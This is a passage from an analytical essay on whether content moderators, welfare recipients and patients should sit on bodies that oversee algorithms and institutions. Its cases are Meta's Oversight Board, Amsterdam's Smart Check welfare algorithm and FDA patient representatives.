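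A moderator sees only some of the filter's mistakes. The 3,000 harmless posts reach her only if their authors appeal or the platform checks a sample, and the 1,000 harmful ones only if somebody reports them. She can describe the kinds of mistakes, but the company's engineers are much better placed to measure how often they happen.

A content moderator may know where a filter's mistake began. Companies train filters on posts that people have labelled. If moderators are told to remove a word wherever it appears, a filter trained on their labels will do the same, even when the people the word insults use it among themselves. A moderator who disagreed with the instruction may have applied it hundreds of times before anyone built the filter. An oversight body would struggle to discover that by studying the software.

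### Between the policy and the review queue

In six online workshops in June and July 2022, Lindsay Blackwell, who has worked for Meta and Twitter, asked 33 practitioners where content moderation goes wrong (*Content Moderation Futures*, 2025). They came from technology companies, universities and nonprofit organisations, and had 230 years of experience between them. Nine had been moderators themselves, for pay or as volunteers.

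Participants first listed the obstacles to moderating well at scale, grouped them and picked their top three. In pairs, they then mapped how the present system works and redrew the map to show what they would want if anything were possible. Finally, participants in each workshop sorted the changes they wanted by whether a company could achieve them in one, five or ten years. Blackwell coded the transcripts by theme. Participants broadly agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. They blamed companies' failures on the pursuit of growth, rules meant to suit the whole world, and reliance on low-paid outside workers.

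The most useful finding for an oversight body is what one researcher called "the gap between policy and protocol". A policy states what a company considers harmful, but reviewers need steps that thousands of people can apply consistently, and those steps may differ from what the policy's writers meant. An oversight body that reads only the policy could approve a rule that nobody enforces as written.

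Time pressure makes this worse. Someone who reviews 600 posts in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and must remember complex rules that often change. Companies track the average time per decision, so a moderator who stops to look up a slang term risks a worse score. Jan Smole, a former manager in TikTok's safety operations, told Blackwell that reviewers cut corners to meet their targets and make mistakes as a result.

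Review software may not show moderators the conversation around a post, and without it they can't tell banter between friends from abuse, however long they take. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates an online community, gave the example of a swear word that is unacceptable in the United States but normal in Australia. Removing it imposes American standards on Australians, but leaving it up exposes other people to a word they read as misogynistic.

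People inside a company can also see when the official reason for a decision isn't the real one. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, recalled foreign governments asking for the removal of "fake accounts" that belonged to real critics. Company leaders sometimes told staff to comply in order to appease those governments. An oversight body that relied on the company's records might see only that staff had removed a fake account.

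Much of this testimony comes from people who worked near moderators but were not moderators themselves. Even the remark that moderators notice new trends but feel they have no voice came from a participant with a background in research and civil society. Blackwell acknowledges that the most precarious workers are missing, because taking part was risky for them and her own professional network was limited. The workshops are good evidence that companies lose information between the policy and the review queue, but weaker evidence of what a contractor in Kenya or the Philippines would tell a board.

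The workshops also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and newer language models can take in more context than the filters participants described. Some of their complaints about software may therefore be out of date, though a better model can still apply a badly written protocol.

### Contractors, volunteers and users

A seat for "a moderator" could go to people who know very different things. Paid contractors usually work for an outsourcing company and apply the platform's rules to strangers' posts. They see many cases, but they had no part in writing the rules and normally don't see a post again after deciding on it.

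Volunteer moderators look after a community, such as a Facebook group or a forum on Reddit. They often set some of its rules, know its regular members and live with the results of a bad decision. But they may know little about how the platform's reviewers work. According to Gilbert, the Reddit staff who deal with volunteer moderators don't work with the team that enforces the site-wide rules.

Users whose posts a platform removes are decision subjects, like the defendant at the bail hearing. They know what the company told them and how the removal affected them. Casey Fiesler, a professor who took part in the workshops, described how TikTok had stopped asking users why they were appealing when they pressed the appeal button. A user could lose the appeal without learning which rule she had broken, and a moderator might handle hundreds of such appeals without knowing this.

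The argument from stake supports a hearing for users more than for moderators. The case for moderators depends almost entirely on their knowledge, and it is strong by the standard of Collins and Evans, because an outsider couldn't pick up the skill by watching for a morning. That knowledge supports giving moderators an advisory role with access to the review instructions, but not extra votes on how much offensive speech a platform should allow, since years of applying a rule don't give anyone special authority over what the rule should be.

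Moderators have a stake as workers in their pay, their quotas and how much distressing material they must look at. Most of this is between them and their employer. Quotas are an exception, because a target that leaves too little time to read a post also harms the person who wrote it.

Companies already ask outsiders for this kind of knowledge without giving them power. Meta has a network of more than 400 "Trusted Partners", including charities and researchers, who report dangerous posts and give advice. One workshop participant had compiled lists for Facebook, without pay, of homophobic and transphobic terms used in the Middle East, but never saw the company apply them. An oversight body should at least tell moderators what it did with their advice.

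It should also talk to moderators away from their managers. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies paid moderation, told Blackwell that workers at outsourcing companies did not seem free to speak during visits. Each also handled so little of the process that they might not understand what designers of new tools were asking. A moderator on a panel would need someone to explain the rest of the system before she could say where her own experience fitted in.

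### Would users trust a panel that included moderators?

Adding moderators to a board might improve its decisions without winning users' trust. The closest evidence comes from *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether people's acceptance of a decision depends on who made it.

They recruited American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 93. Each participant saw four real posts from a set of nine that had sharply divided people in an earlier survey. The posts might have counted as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. The researchers chose at random whether to tell participants that Facebook had removed a post or left it up. They attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of six experts and one to a jury of six randomly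 selected users.

Participants then rated five statements about the process from 1 to 5, including whether it was fair and whether Facebook should keep using it. The researchers added the ratings into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. At the end, participants named the processes they found most and least trustworthy and most and least impartial.

| Who made the decision | Legitimacy compared with the expert panel | Named most trustworthy | Named least trustworthy | Named most impartial | Named least impartial |
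|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | – | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Paid contractor | −1.02 (not significant) | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Jury of users | −1.68 | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | −1.81 | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |

The researchers had expected the jury to do better than the experts because it is more democratic. The jury did worse, although both groups had six members, discussed the case by video and reached a unanimous decision. In their comments, participants worried that jurors would apply their own beliefs and that almost anyone could end up on a jury.

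Whether participants agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they found it much more than who had made it. Before seeing each decision, they had said what they thought should happen to the post. Each step towards agreement on a five-point scale raised the legitimacy score by 1.87 points, slightly more than the gap between experts and algorithms. The difference between full disagreement and full agreement was about 7.4 points. The expert panel didn't noticeably weaken this effect, so people who disliked a decision rated it less legitimate whoever had made it.

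The jurors were random users with some training, whereas lived-experience members would be there because of what they know, so this result does not necessarily count against seating people without professional credentials. The researchers described the experts as having expertise in content moderation, human rights and digital rights, but did not say how they had acquired it. A board could truthfully describe someone who has reviewed content for ten years as an expert in content moderation.

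Of the 31 participants who named the contractor as least trustworthy, 19 objected to one person deciding alone, and 12 objected that a contractor would carry out the platform's agenda. Fewer than 5% of all participants doubted contractors' background or expertise. A former moderator on an independent panel would neither decide alone nor be paid by the platform, so these objections would mostly not apply.

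Nobody in the experiment saw a panel that mixed moderators with lawyers, so this remains a guess. Pan and colleagues also tested only how rules are enforced, and users might want different people to write them. The sample was small, and the gap between experts and contractors could plausibly be zero or about two points. Even so, adding a moderator to a panel probably wouldn't win over users who dislike a platform's decisions, because no process in the study came close to doing that.

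### Who sits on Meta's Oversight Board?

Meta's Oversight Board rules on disputed posts and advises the company on its policies. In the initial selection process, described by Harris (2019) in *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process*, Facebook would pick the co-chairs and then choose the other members with them, up to a planned total of 40. Lawyers would screen out anyone with a conflict of interest, including all current and former Facebook employees and their spouses.

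In April 2023, Meta gave up its role in choosing new members of the Oversight Board. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a membership committee identifies the regions and expertise the Board lacks, interviews candidates and recommends some to the existing members, who vote on each one. The managers of the company that runs the Board then make the formal appointment. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The bylaws require members from seven regions of the world but reserve no seat for a moderator or for a user whose post Meta has removed.

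In April 2026 the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* listed 20 people. Thirteen have a law degree or teach law, including a former vice president of the European Court of Human Rights and a former US federal judge. Four others have worked as journalists. The remaining three are a communications professor who used to be a media regulator, a political scientist at the Cato Institute and a former prime minister of Denmark. Carozza and San Martín announced in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that Khaled Mansour, a writer and former United Nations spokesperson, had become a co-chair.

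None of the 20 biographies mentions paid or voluntary work as a moderator. A short biography can leave out an early job or an online hobby, so a member may still have done this work, but the Board evidently didn't think it worth mentioning. One member, the law professor Nicolas Suzor, lists content moderation among his fields of research. Tawakkol Karman, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, faced imprisonment for her activism in Yemen, so she knows from experience what it is like to be punished for speaking. That experience is valuable on a board meant to protect free expression, though it concerns governments more than the work of reviewing content.

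The ban on former employees, as Harris described it, has an obvious purpose, since users would have little reason to trust a board full of Facebook's old staff. But it also excludes many of the people who know how the company applies its rules. Harris did not say whether it covered moderators who worked for an outsourcing company. Volunteers who run Facebook groups aren't employees and could nominate themselves to the Oversight Board, though its 2025 bylaws let it reject candidates with conflicts of interest.

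The Board could recruit a former moderator from another platform, who would know the work but have no loyalty to Meta. It could also consult moderators case by case, since one person can't know the slang of every region and the members together speak just over 30 languages. The original plan already let members call on outside experts about local context, and a moderator who had reviewed posts in Amharic for three years would be a sensible choice for a case from Ethiopia.

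The Board's advice extends well beyond single posts. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by December 2025, though a response may be a refusal. Before the Board issues a recommendation, a moderator could point out that reviewers would have no time to follow it or that their software doesn't show the information it requires. The Board has time to start consulting moderators this way because Meta has committed funding through 2028, according to Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

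### Unions and works councils

Participants in the workshops wanted companies to stop outsourcing moderation, pay for the skill it requires and give online communities more power to govern themselves. One suggested rotating volunteers so that they don't burn out. Robyn Caplan, a researcher, liked the comparison of an online community to a shared garden, but said that at present it was as if Monsanto came in and sold the vegetables. Blackwell concludes that the people who do this work, both contractors and well-paid office staff, should organise, but does not propose seats on oversight bodies.

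In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi to press for better pay, secure jobs and mental health care. Better working conditions could indirectly improve moderation, since a reviewer with a lower quota has more time to read each post. But an agreement about working conditions wouldn't by itself give moderators data on how often a filter is wrong or a way to correct it.

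German law gives employees more direct power over technology. They can elect a works council to represent them to management. An employer needs the council's consent before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides can't agree. A 2021 change also made it easier for a council to bring in an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system. Moderators can use these rights to limit software that times their decisions or scores their accuracy. The rights don't cover how a filter treats users' posts, unless the same system also monitors staff.

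A works council also can't guarantee that the jobs will last. In 2025 TikTok planned to replace its moderation team in Berlin, about 150 people, with AI and outside contractors. The team went on strike that July, and their union, ver.di, demanded severance pay and longer notice periods. The demands were reasonable, but meeting them would not have shown whether the new system judged posts well.

A union's duty is to its members, while an oversight body has to consider users as well. If a filter became more accurate than people at finding a certain kind of scam, switching to it would benefit users, but moderators would lose their jobs. The oversight body would be wrong to block the filter for that reason, though the union would be right to bargain over the redundancies.

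### When the filter threatens the moderator's job

The same problem arises for an individual moderator who joins a panel to review a filter that may replace her. She has a reason to exaggerate its mistakes. If she still works for one of the platform's contractors, she also has a reason to play them down, because her employer wants to keep the platform happy. Defendants may have strong feelings about a bail tool, but their wages don't usually depend on the company that owns it.

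Automation could also serve a moderator's interests. A filter that removes the most disturbing videos before anyone sees them could spare her real harm. In practice, though, Stenzel and colleagues point out that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. She might therefore welcome one filter and oppose another for reasons unrelated to keeping her job.

The company also has a financial interest, since a filter costs less than a workforce. Disabato told Blackwell that at Facebook, anything that reduced harm also reduced engagement, which the company used to measure its success. A panel should therefore question the company's account of the filter as closely as it questions a moderator's.

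A panel can check many of a moderator's claims without trusting her. Suppose she reports that the filter keeps removing harmless posts in a particular dialect. The panel could draw 400 of the removed posts in that dialect at random and ask several of its speakers to judge them, without saying that a filter had removed them. If the speakers judged 60 of the posts harmless, the estimated error rate would be 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points.

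A current moderator's opinion that the platform should keep human reviewers is harder to test, so her personal stake in the outcome matters more. She could declare that interest and leave the recommendation to others, but still help decide which mistakes to look for. A former moderator with no plans to return would have less to gain, but her knowledge would soon be out of date as the rules and software changed. A panel could reasonably include someone who recently left the job and take evidence from current moderators.

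## What happened when benefit recipients reviewed Amsterdam's welfare algorithm?

In late 2021, Amsterdam officials told an advisory council about a new algorithm for checking benefit applications. The council included people living on those benefits, and in March 2022 it told the city to stop. The city removed some of the features the council had objected to, tried the algorithm on real applicants in 2023, and abandoned it that November. The case is useful because the trial tested some of the council's objections.

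### Fifteen facts about an applicant

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can ask for bank records or summon the applicant to city hall, and they sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

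The city began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) in 2019 to take over caseworkers' initial screening of applications. It used 15 features, including whether the applicant had claimed before, what assets they had and how many addresses the city had on file for them. A risk score above 0.56 flagged the application for further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. A flag alone therefore couldn't take away anyone's benefit, but it could lead to an investigator visiting their home.

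The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that past investigations are a skewed sample. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

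### The Participation Council says no

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the city's rules for the Participation Council, allowed at most 15 members. At least a third of the seats were reserved for benefit recipients and other clients sitting in a personal capacity. Organisations that represent clients, including trade unions, could each hold one of the remaining seats. Some members might therefore never have applied for benefits.

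The mayor and aldermen, who form the city's executive, had to consider the council's advice explicitly but could reject it. They also had to ensure that serving on the council did not harm any client's dealings with the benefits office. Members who received benefits needed this protection because they might have to criticise the office that paid them.

According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the Smart Check team gave the council an in-depth presentation on the algorithm's purpose, its data, the bias analysis and the effect on caseworkers' jobs. After two more meetings, the members were still not convinced. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. She had good reason, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud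 after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In its March 2022 advice, the council objected to features such as year of birth because it thought treating age as a sign of likely fraud was discriminatory. It called the use of personal data disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

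The complaint about democratic control was well founded. Amsterdam's elected city council did not hear about the project until March 2023, a year after the Participation Council's letter and the same month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to vote.

Whether the use of data was disproportionate is harder to settle. According to the register entry, Smart Check relied on the population register and the income department's own records, so the city already held much of the information. But Smart Check would have scored every applicant to find a small minority, and no statistic can determine how much intrusion finding them justifies. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

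### A bias that changed direction

The team dropped age and some other features in response to the Participation Council's feedback. In May 2022 the team ran the initial model and found heavy bias against migrants and men.

To measure that bias, city officials had to choose a definition of fairness. They chose to compare the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, converted below to figures per 1,000 people in each group.

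| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's definition, because it wrongly flagged 177 of them and only 137 Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so the results look biased against Dutch applicants if fairness means that flags should be equally reliable for everyone. The officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that the city should spread this burden evenly. That is a sensible value judgement, but recipients had at least as good a claim as officials to make it.

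To correct the bias, the team changed the weight of past cases in the training data. It gave less weight to cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had been worth investigating, and more to cases in which such an applicant had done nothing wrong. It did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. The gap nearly disappeared in tests, so the team went ahead with the pilot and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

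| Who or what chose the applications | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western nearly twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western | The team did not try to correct this gap |
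| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot was supposed to detect more unlawful applications with fewer false alarms and less bias. According to Lighthouse, the number of investigations rose instead, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The bias also reversed, which is harder to explain.

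The city's account is more favourable. It states that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. Lighthouse had to rely on totals calculated by the city, because privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, Lighthouse published its data, and its finding is better supported than the city's. Lighthouse also reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, which would have left the city unable to compare the two methods side by side. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

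"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the bias result. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men, the same percentage gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30. Either way, the city could not show that the model treated people equally, and it had made that a condition of continuing.

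### How and when the project ended

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who had informally advised the city on its AI systems, recommended ending Smart Check. He argued that it inevitably risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. He also doubted that a city should use AI on people as vulnerable as benefit applicants.

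Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop. His stated reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project team had wanted about another year of testing.

Sources give different dates for the pilot: April to August 2023 according to the city, April to July in the register, and June to August according to Lighthouse. The city's account puts a council committee's discussion of the final evaluation in February 2023, but this must mean February 2024, because the evaluation dates from the end of 2023. After a technical session in March, the city council agreed on 17 April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the algorithm further.

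The alderman decided in November 2023 to end the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, which contradicts the newsroom's own methodology and the city's account. Accounts that put it in 2025 probably use the date of the journalists' investigation (June) or of the last change to the register entry (September).

### Was the council right, ignored or useful?

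Van der Vliet was not surprised by the pilot's result. She told the reporters that the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the Participation Council had opposed the trial. But the council had warned about features such as age, which the city removed before the pilot. The biases that then appeared concerned sex and nationality, neither of which was among the 15 features, so nobody could have found them by reading the list. Like the people who rated a bail tool's features in the American survey, council members could judge the algorithm's inputs, but finding bias in its outputs required statistical tests.

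The council's broader judgement, that the algorithm would add too little to justify the risk, has held up better. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group". If he is right, its refusal is weaker evidence of good judgement, because a council that rejected every algorithm would also have rejected the ones that failed. One case can't show whether this council would have done that. But its members gave reasons that the city could examine, and de Zwart's advice repeated two of them, the risk of discrimination and insufficient benefit.

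The pilot's results explain the alderman's change of course better than de Zwart's status as an academic does. The timing also fits a more cynical explanation, that the city ignored recipients until an academic agreed with them, because the project continued for twenty months after the council's advice and ended within weeks of de Zwart's. However, de Zwart had also warned the city before the pilot that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall and still leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example. Lighthouse later found a similar side effect, in which correcting for nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Officials went ahead despite de Zwart's first warning too, and the pilot's results came before his second.

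The city prefers a third reading, that the council's advice improved the tool. It did in one respect: the council called the use of age discriminatory, and the city stopped using it. It is unknown whether this made the results fairer, because Lighthouse's figures compare the model before and after reweighting, not with and without age. The council had also asked the city to abandon the algorithm, so removing a few features met only part of its objection. Arnstein would have called this placation. The advice changed the algorithm's inputs, but there is little sign that it affected the decision to run the pilot or to stop it.

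### What would a vote have changed?

A veto in March 2022 would have kept nearly 1,600 applicants out of the pilot. It would also have saved part of the money spent on the project, which the city estimates at €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

An early veto would not have given applicants a fair system. After Smart Check was stopped, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. For that reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described stopping it as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet replied that the Participation Council had always said the existing process discriminated. An early veto might have prevented the comparison that gave her figures to support this.

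Giving the Participation Council an ordinary vote would probably have achieved nothing. If the council, the data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had each held one vote, the recipients' side would have lost three to one. There was also no obvious place to cast such a vote, because even the elected city council did not get one before the pilot.

A binding vote in spring 2023 could have done more good. By then the city had tested the model on earlier applications. Experts had rechecked the ones it flagged, and the applicants had faced no consequences. Voting members could have demanded a similar test on new applications before anyone was investigated because of their score. That test might well have revealed the reversed bias. The Participation Council had stopped engaging with the project a year earlier, but a binding vote might have given its members more reason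 to stay.

Recipients also wanted changes that could not have come from a vote on Smart Check. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should pay more attention to rising living costs, the burden of documenting every change in a person's circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied.

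### A new council with different members

The Participation Council only briefly outlasted the algorithm. The executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024, before making its final decision on Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, but gives no details and does not mention Smart Check. The rules had required an evaluation every three years, and nothing published suggests that the city was punishing the Participation Council for its advice, though the timing looks awkward. In the meantime, the city was to consult organisations that represent recipients, with no regulation governing how.

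A year later the city created the Participation Act Advisory Council, named after the law that governs social assistance. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the council has six to twelve members and can still only advise. It gets more help than its predecessor, with six weeks to respond instead of four and city staff who explain policy questions and write up the advice as members wish. That could make a technical briefing like the one on Smart Check easier to follow, but it also means that city employees write up any criticism the council makes of the city.

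The executive has more control over membership. It appoints the independent chair and chose the first members. It can also withdraw an appointment for poor performance or "other weighty reasons" without a request from the council. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The official reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who reviewed Smart Check as a member.

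In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) widened eligibility for the council to include former recipients, people with professional experience of the benefits system and volunteers who know many recipients. The aim is now for at least six members to be clients or representatives of client organisations. Representatives could fill all six places, so the council could meet that aim without any current recipients. The old rules reserved a third of the seats for clients. Having no current recipients would be a loss if related experience is a poor substitute for claiming the benefit itself, as the British survey of claimants suggested. The new rules also have no equivalent of the old clause that protected recipients from being disadvantaged at the benefits office because they had served on the council.

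## What have seats for patients achieved in medicine?

American patients began helping to run local health centres in the 1960s and advising on drug approvals in the 1990s, so medicine has a much longer record of lived-experience members than courts or welfare offices do. Patients clearly changed how researchers test drugs. It is much harder to tell whether giving a patient a vote changes a committee's decisions.

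### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

The best-documented success began before patients had formal seats. In the 1980s, American AIDS activists started to challenge how researchers tested new drugs. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how they got scientists to take them seriously.

Most of the leading activists taught themselves the science. They went to conferences, read trial plans and got help from sympathetic doctors. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he discovered the protest group ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he came to regard Harrington as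 an important contributor. Harrington had acquired what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

The activists could also put pressure on researchers. More than 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988, and a similar number protested in 1990 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Researchers also needed patients who would join their trials and follow the instructions, and the activists could plausibly claim to know what those patients would accept.

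Much of the argument was about who could take part in trials. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results. Many AIDS researchers wanted patients who were as alike as possible and took no other medicines, because a mixed group makes it harder to tell what the drug did. Terry Sutton, an activist with an infection that threatened his sight, could not join one trial because he had already taken another drug for it. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial.

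Patients knew that some people lied to get into these trials and that others broke the rules after joining. Researchers could not see this in their data. Restrictions meant to keep the data clean were therefore making some of it unreliable, to an unknown extent.

The activists took their remedy partly from professionals. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" trials, which include the varied patients doctors treat in practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited a newsletter on AIDS treatments, publicised the idea in 1988. Activists argued, with support from some biostatisticians, that admitting more kinds of patients would be fairer and would produce results that applied to more people. They won broader entry criteria, more diverse participants and permission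 for participants to take other medicines during a trial.

Epstein's account is more convincing because researchers as well as activists credited the movement with a real contribution. A history of this kind can't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway, or whether the new trials identified good drugs sooner.

As the leading activists became experts, they grew apart from other patients. Epstein borrows the terms "lay expert" and "lay lay" for the two groups that formed in the movement. The lay experts were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. When hopes of an early cure faded and doctors disagreed about how much the existing drugs helped, some lay experts came to favour the stricter trials that activists had criticised. Other activists accused them of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent, and such disputes contributed to splits in several cities.

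The activists who became experts may simply have learned that a loosely designed trial can fail to show patients whether a drug works. Epstein found little or no evidence that officials and researchers had co-opted them. But their opinions had become a poorer guide to what other patients wanted. One activist, looking back while finishing medical school, told Epstein: "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

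### A patient on the drug committee

By the mid-1990s, activists were voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug research. The FDA, which decides whether companies may sell a drug, was also creating seats for patients. According to an FDA timeline, the agency opened an Office of AIDS Coordination in 1988, first had a patient representative on an advisory committee in 1993, and gave representatives voting rights in 1996.

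For its first two decades, the FDA's Patient Representative Program depended largely on the support of the agency's leaders. Congress gave it a firmer basis in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, according to *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026), which proposes a similar scheme for AI. Section 1137 of the Act requires the agency to seek patients' views, partly by encouraging representatives to take part in meetings with companies, and to look for representatives with little or no financial interest in the industry. It does not guarantee patients a committee seat or a vote.

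The programme now has more than 200 representatives. To qualify, a person must have had the disease or been the main carer of someone who had it. The FDA also asks for knowledge of the available treatments, willingness to speak in public, and the ability to be objective while representing other people's concerns. Representatives don't need a scientific background. The agency trains them in how it works and sends them documents two to three weeks before each meeting. It pays them for their time at meetings and covers their travel. They serve four-year terms, although the FDA warns that it may never call on some of them.

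Each representative becomes a special government employee, a temporary official who must obey federal ethics rules. Staff screen representatives for conflicts of interest before they start work, and in return the representatives can see confidential information. Bedfordshire's police ethics panel had no such arrangement, and its members could not see some documents, partly because they had not been vetted.

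Patient representatives can vote on committees that review drugs and biologic treatments, but can only advise on panels that review medical devices. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*, based on 2024 interviews with 30 current and former committee members, criticises this inconsistency and adds that some committees have no patient representative. Most of those must be committees that don't review drugs, because *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) counted a patient representative at 233 of the 234 voting meetings that drug committees held between 2013 and 2022.

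According to Lenhart, FDA employees have praised the representatives' "street sense", and representatives often ask questions that would otherwise never come up. But the representatives have complained that they don't know what effect they have on decisions.

### Do patients' votes change decisions?

FDA committees as a whole have considerable influence. From 2010 to 2021, the agency's decision matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases (88%), according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). But the agency asked its committees to vote less and less often over the same period, which made a voting seat less valuable.

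The study behind those figures, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, did not separate patients' votes from scientists' votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* comes slightly closer by separating temporary members, who include the patient representatives, from permanent members. Temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's later action at 87.5% of 88 meetings and permanent members' at 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But meetings averaged between seven and eight temporary members, usually only one of them a patient representative, so the comparison is almost no evidence of how patients vote.

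A median of 15 members took part in these meetings, and only three of the 88 votes were tied, so a single vote rarely settles the outcome. A representative has a better chance of influencing the decision by changing other members' minds, and the FDA describes contributing to the discussion as each member's main impact. This influence would be difficult to measure because almost every drug meeting includes a patient, which leaves hardly any meetings for comparison. Researchers could instead ask members to record their views privately before and after the representative speaks.

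There is more research on patients who speak during the public part of a meeting but do not sit on the committee. A team led by Leah Rand of Harvard Medical School analysed 1,481 statements from 155 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Patients and their families made up 48% of the speakers, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval*. Of all the speakers, 82% supported approval and 11% opposed it. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that patients who had taken a drug in a trial offered insight into products that were not yet on the market.

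Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* notes that Rand's team did not set out to measure whether this testimony affected votes. *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?*, by the consultancy 3D Communications, did look for a connection. It reports that committees voted for approval at 79% of meetings where the public comments were positive and at 50% of those where they were negative. But a drug that works well is likely to attract both grateful patients and favourable votes, so the same pattern could appear even if the comments had no effect on the votes.

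### Industry money and desperation

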